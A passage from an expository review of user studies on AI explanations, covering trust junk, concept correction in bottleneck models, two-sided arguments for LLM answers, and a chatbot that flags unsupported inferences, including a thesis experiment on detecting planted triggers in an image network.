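*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, an Oxford thesis (Nicolson, 2024), describes a more direct test. Competition organisers had tampered with an image network so that certain triggers made it give particular wrong answers. For example, when a picture contained a fork, the network answered "cicada" about 31% of the time. To make a concept vector without a set of examples, Nicolson's method takes the vector that an image-and-text model gives a word and converts it into a direction in the network's activation space. For each affected class, Nicolson listed the five concepts whose influence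 on that class had grown most relative to an ordinary network. Online workers saw only these words and had to pick the trigger from eight options.

On average, 29% of 100 workers chose correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The results for the 12 triggers ranged from 8% to 74%, and four were at 8%. Some of the lists had no visible connection to the trigger, so the explanations themselves were at least partly at fault. In practice the task would be harder, because nobody supplies a list of options that includes the answer. But a user who can test further words may do better. Nicolson's team, who knew which classes the organisers had tampered with and could test their own ideas, identified all four secret triggers.

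People can also form a false picture from details that are all true. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black male law graduate will fail the bar exam and every other graduate will pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates and asked them to judge whether each candidate would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw charts of the candidate's grades and other scores, along with three similar candidates. "Trust junk" is an existing term for such additions, which raise trust without giving useful information about the model.

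People with the most details agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). In the group with the fewest details, 12 of 28 people noticed possible unfairness by race or gender, more than in either other group. Only three of the 83 people partly identified what the model used, and no one identified it fully.

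The explanations were designed without any measure of how much each property mattered, so people had to notice the pattern from eight examples, and it is understandable that they didn't. But the extra details encouraged them to think that the model considered grades and class rank, much as labeling a concept "size" would hide a classifier's use of rulers. The study is evidence about explanations in general, but it didn't use concept vectors or concept scores, so it can't show how often people draw false conclusions from those.

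### Letting people correct the concepts

Letting people correct the concept scores in a concept bottleneck model might help them notice when the model is wrong. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with 12 dermatology clinicians, who each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis. The model's diagnosis was right for 70% of the photographs. All the clinicians could change the concept scores, and half also saw heatmaps. Seven of the 12 changed scores, in 32 of the 120 cases.

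When the clinicians didn't change any scores, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, about 12 points above its accuracy of 70%. When they did change scores, their diagnosis matched the model's original one 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the scores helps people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. But the clinicians chose when to change a score. They may have done so mainly when the diagnosis already looked doubtful, in which case they would have agreed less often anyway. The model's accuracy in the 32 cases where they changed scores may also have differed from 70%.

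According to the paper's overall percentages, the clinicians were right in 94 cases and the model in 84, and the clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 93. If everyone chose one of the two conditions, exactly one side was right in each of the 27 disagreements, so the clinicians overruled about 18 of the model's 36 wrong diagnoses and about nine of its 84 right ones. That means they accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. No group worked without the model, so it is impossible to say how many of these mistakes the clinicians would have made on their own.

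The study also gives some evidence that the model and the clinicians use concepts differently. The clinicians' changes generally made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights the concepts differently from the way people would. A clinician who corrects a sign would expect the diagnosis to respond as a colleague's would. However, only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis at all, and nearly half of them looked more like experiments than corrections. Leakage could also explain why better concept scores mostly didn't improve the diagnoses. The clinicians who changed scores were right in 78.6% of their own diagnoses and the others in 78.0%, so there is no sign that making changes affected their accuracy.

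Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing concepts such as the total of the player's hand raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Each group had only 13 people. Those who changed concepts did not play significantly better than those who didn't. A card total is exact, so people are unlikely to misunderstand its name.

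Bogani and colleagues ran much larger experiments and included people who worked without the model. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received one of four kinds of support. The shares of correct answers were:

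| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

Overall, seeing the concepts helped people little more than seeing only the model's answer, and the differences between the three kinds of model support were not significant in either experiment. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This difference was barely significant and suggests that concepts can sometimes help people reject a wrong answer.

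People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. With the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed something and 79% when they hadn't. With the emails, where it was harder to say whether a concept was present, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and their accuracy didn't improve.

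About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, this group's accuracy on the birds rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. But this comparison is unfair, because it removes the least active people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails, so motivation probably isn't the whole explanation. Motivation may still matter more in an unfamiliar task, where people have to look carefully at each picture.

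Corrections should help most when people have information the model lacks. Furby and colleagues cite a text recommendation system whose recommendations became 20–47% more accurate when users edited its concepts. Those users were presumably correcting a description of their own interests, about which they had more information than the system.

These experiments on concept explanations do not cover cases where a score looks right but has the wrong meaning. Bogani and colleagues chose bird photographs that clearly showed every relevant feature, so people could check the scores by looking at the photographs. Checking this way would not reveal leakage.

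### When the reasons look wrong

People might reject a right answer if they see a mistake in the concepts. Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in an exploratory analysis of the cases in the bird experiment where the model was right. Among people who couldn't correct the concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of accepting the right answer by an estimated 0.72. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so there may have been no effect. For people who could correct the concepts, the estimate was 1.21, and the difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042). No picture had more than two concept errors, which made any effect hard to detect. The analysis suggests that being able to correct a concept affects how people respond to an error, but it doesn't establish that the errors made anyone reject right answers.

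People may also object to reasons that describe the model accurately. In a study in Nicolson's thesis, sonographers estimated gestational age (how far along a pregnancy is) with help from a model that explained its estimates by comparing the image with prototypes, which are stored examples. Nicolson finds that explanations can lower both trust and performance when they don't match how the sonographers reach an estimate themselves. The sonographers also disagreed about whether the explanations were helpful.

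Prototypes are not named concepts, so the study is only indirect evidence about concept explanations. It still shows why trust is a poor measure of their quality. An expert may reject a model that uses an unusual but reliable sign if the explanation faithfully reports that sign, but would not reject it if the explanation unfaithfully listed the expert's usual criteria. As Lucieri and colleagues hoped, physicians may well trust a classifier more when an explanation lists familiar signs, but this may happen whether or not the classifier uses those signs.

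### Reasons for and against an answer

One can give people arguments for and against a model's answer, instead of an explanation of how the model reached it, and let them judge. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with 125 high-school graduates in five equal groups. Each person judged whether a language model's answers to eight difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering) or a summary of it. Others saw arguments that a second model had written afterwards, either only for the answer or both for and against it.

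| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided arguments raised people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while reasoning traces raised acceptance only of right ones. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that both kinds of explanation persuade people whether or not the answer is right. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

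Arguments on both sides gave the best result for wrong answers, but the evidence is weak. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so if we treat the judgments as independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The 7.3-point gap between no explanation and two-sided arguments is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly 30% of the time. The main text includes no significance tests.

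The same study gives clearer evidence that explanations can leave people with a false picture of how an AI reached its answer. In 83.0% of cases, people said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the arguments and had played no part in producing the answer. People therefore found the equivalent of Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator more helpful than the model's own text. The traces may not be faithful either, so the ratings don't show that people preferred the wrong explanation to the right one. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

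A two-sided concept explanation could list the evidence that a network uses irregular streaks alongside the evidence that it uses something else. People would then be judging an account of the model, whereas in the study they judged an answer.

### Saying what an explanation leaves out

Some false beliefs come from inferences that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: how much each property contributed, the smallest changes that would produce a better score, and curves showing how the score would respond if one property changed.

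The participants usually understood what each explanation showed. But when they needed other information, they often filled the gap with a guess about how the explanation worked:

- Seven of the nine thought that the properties in the smallest set of changes were the most important for the current score. A property can matter a great deal and still not need to change.
- All nine used the shape of the curves to judge how important each property was, although the curves show only the effect of changing it.
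- All nine assumed that one applicant's curves would also apply to other applicants.

Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to rely on one favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations didn't reliably correct the mistakes either, because it never told people why their original inference was wrong.

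Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and offers one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported inferences, for both the contributions and the curves. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three remedies, because the chatbot targets the mistaken inference itself. But people who recognise that an explanation can't answer their question may still misunderstand the model.

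Concept explanations invite similar mistakes, though the study didn't use them. Someone who sees a TCAV score of 0.9 for "irregular streaks" may think that streaks account for 90% of the diagnosis. A useful note beside the score would correct this and warn that the vector may be entangled. It could also list the concepts the researchers tested, which would show a dermatologist that rulers and dark corners were not among them, although it couldn't identify a shortcut that nobody had thought of.
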